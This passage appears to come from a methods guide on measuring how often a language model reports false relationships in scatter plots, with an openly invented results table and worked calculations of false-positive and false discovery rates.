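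The open question should come before the multiple-choice question, or the listed answers will influence the description. Asking the two questions in separate conversations is better still. The listed answers should include "no relationship" and "cannot tell" as separate choices, because only "cannot tell" is an abstention.

Each question about a plot should be asked several times. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends rewording the instructions and shuffling the answer options between runs to check whether the results depend on the wording or the order. This advice concerns simulated survey answers, but it applies equally well to questions about plots.

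The analyst should also decide in advance how to grade mentions of a slight tilt. Whoever grades the open answers should not know which kind of plot each one describes.

The table below shows invented results for the first run of such a test. For simplicity, we assume that the model always got the direction right when it reported a real relationship.

| Plots | Question | Reported a relationship | "No relationship" | "Cannot tell" |
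|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a relationship | Open | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 null | Open | 30 | 62 | 8 |
| 20 blank | Open | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 with a relationship | Listed answers | 77 | 17 | 6 |
| 100 null | Listed answers | 12 | 78 | 10 |
| 20 blank | Listed answers | 0 | 3 | 17 |

The false-positive rate is 30 percent when the question is open-ended and 12 percent when the possible answers are listed. The 95 percent Wilson intervals are 22 to 40 percent and 7 to 20 percent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

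The list made the model more cautious about reporting a relationship, but no better at telling real plots from null ones. The model reported fewer false relationships with the list, but it also found fewer real ones, 77 instead of 92. The measure d′ from signal detection theory, which combines the rates of correct and false reports, is about 1.9 for both questions. The correction for guessing would not show that the model had only become more cautious.

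When asked the open question, the model reported a relationship in 6 of the 20 blank plots, the same 30 percent as for the null plots. Misread points can't explain a trend reported in an empty plot, so some of the other false claims may also come from a tendency to report trends. With only 20 blank plots, the true rate could be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent.

Repeated runs show whether the model makes the same false claim about a plot each time. Suppose 25 of the 30 null plots with a false claim got the same claim in all five runs. A majority vote would not remove those errors, though an accidental tilt in the points may explain many of them. The intervals should still be based on the 100 null plots, not the 500 answers.

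The analyst can also use these rates to calculate a false discovery rate for real use. If 100 of 1,000 plots contained a relationship, about 75 percent of this model's findings would be false when it is asked the open question (270 false and 92 true) and 58 percent when it is given listed answers (108 false and 77 true).

Real files also have column names, so a second test that plots the same points with suggestive labels would show how many more false claims the model makes because of the names.
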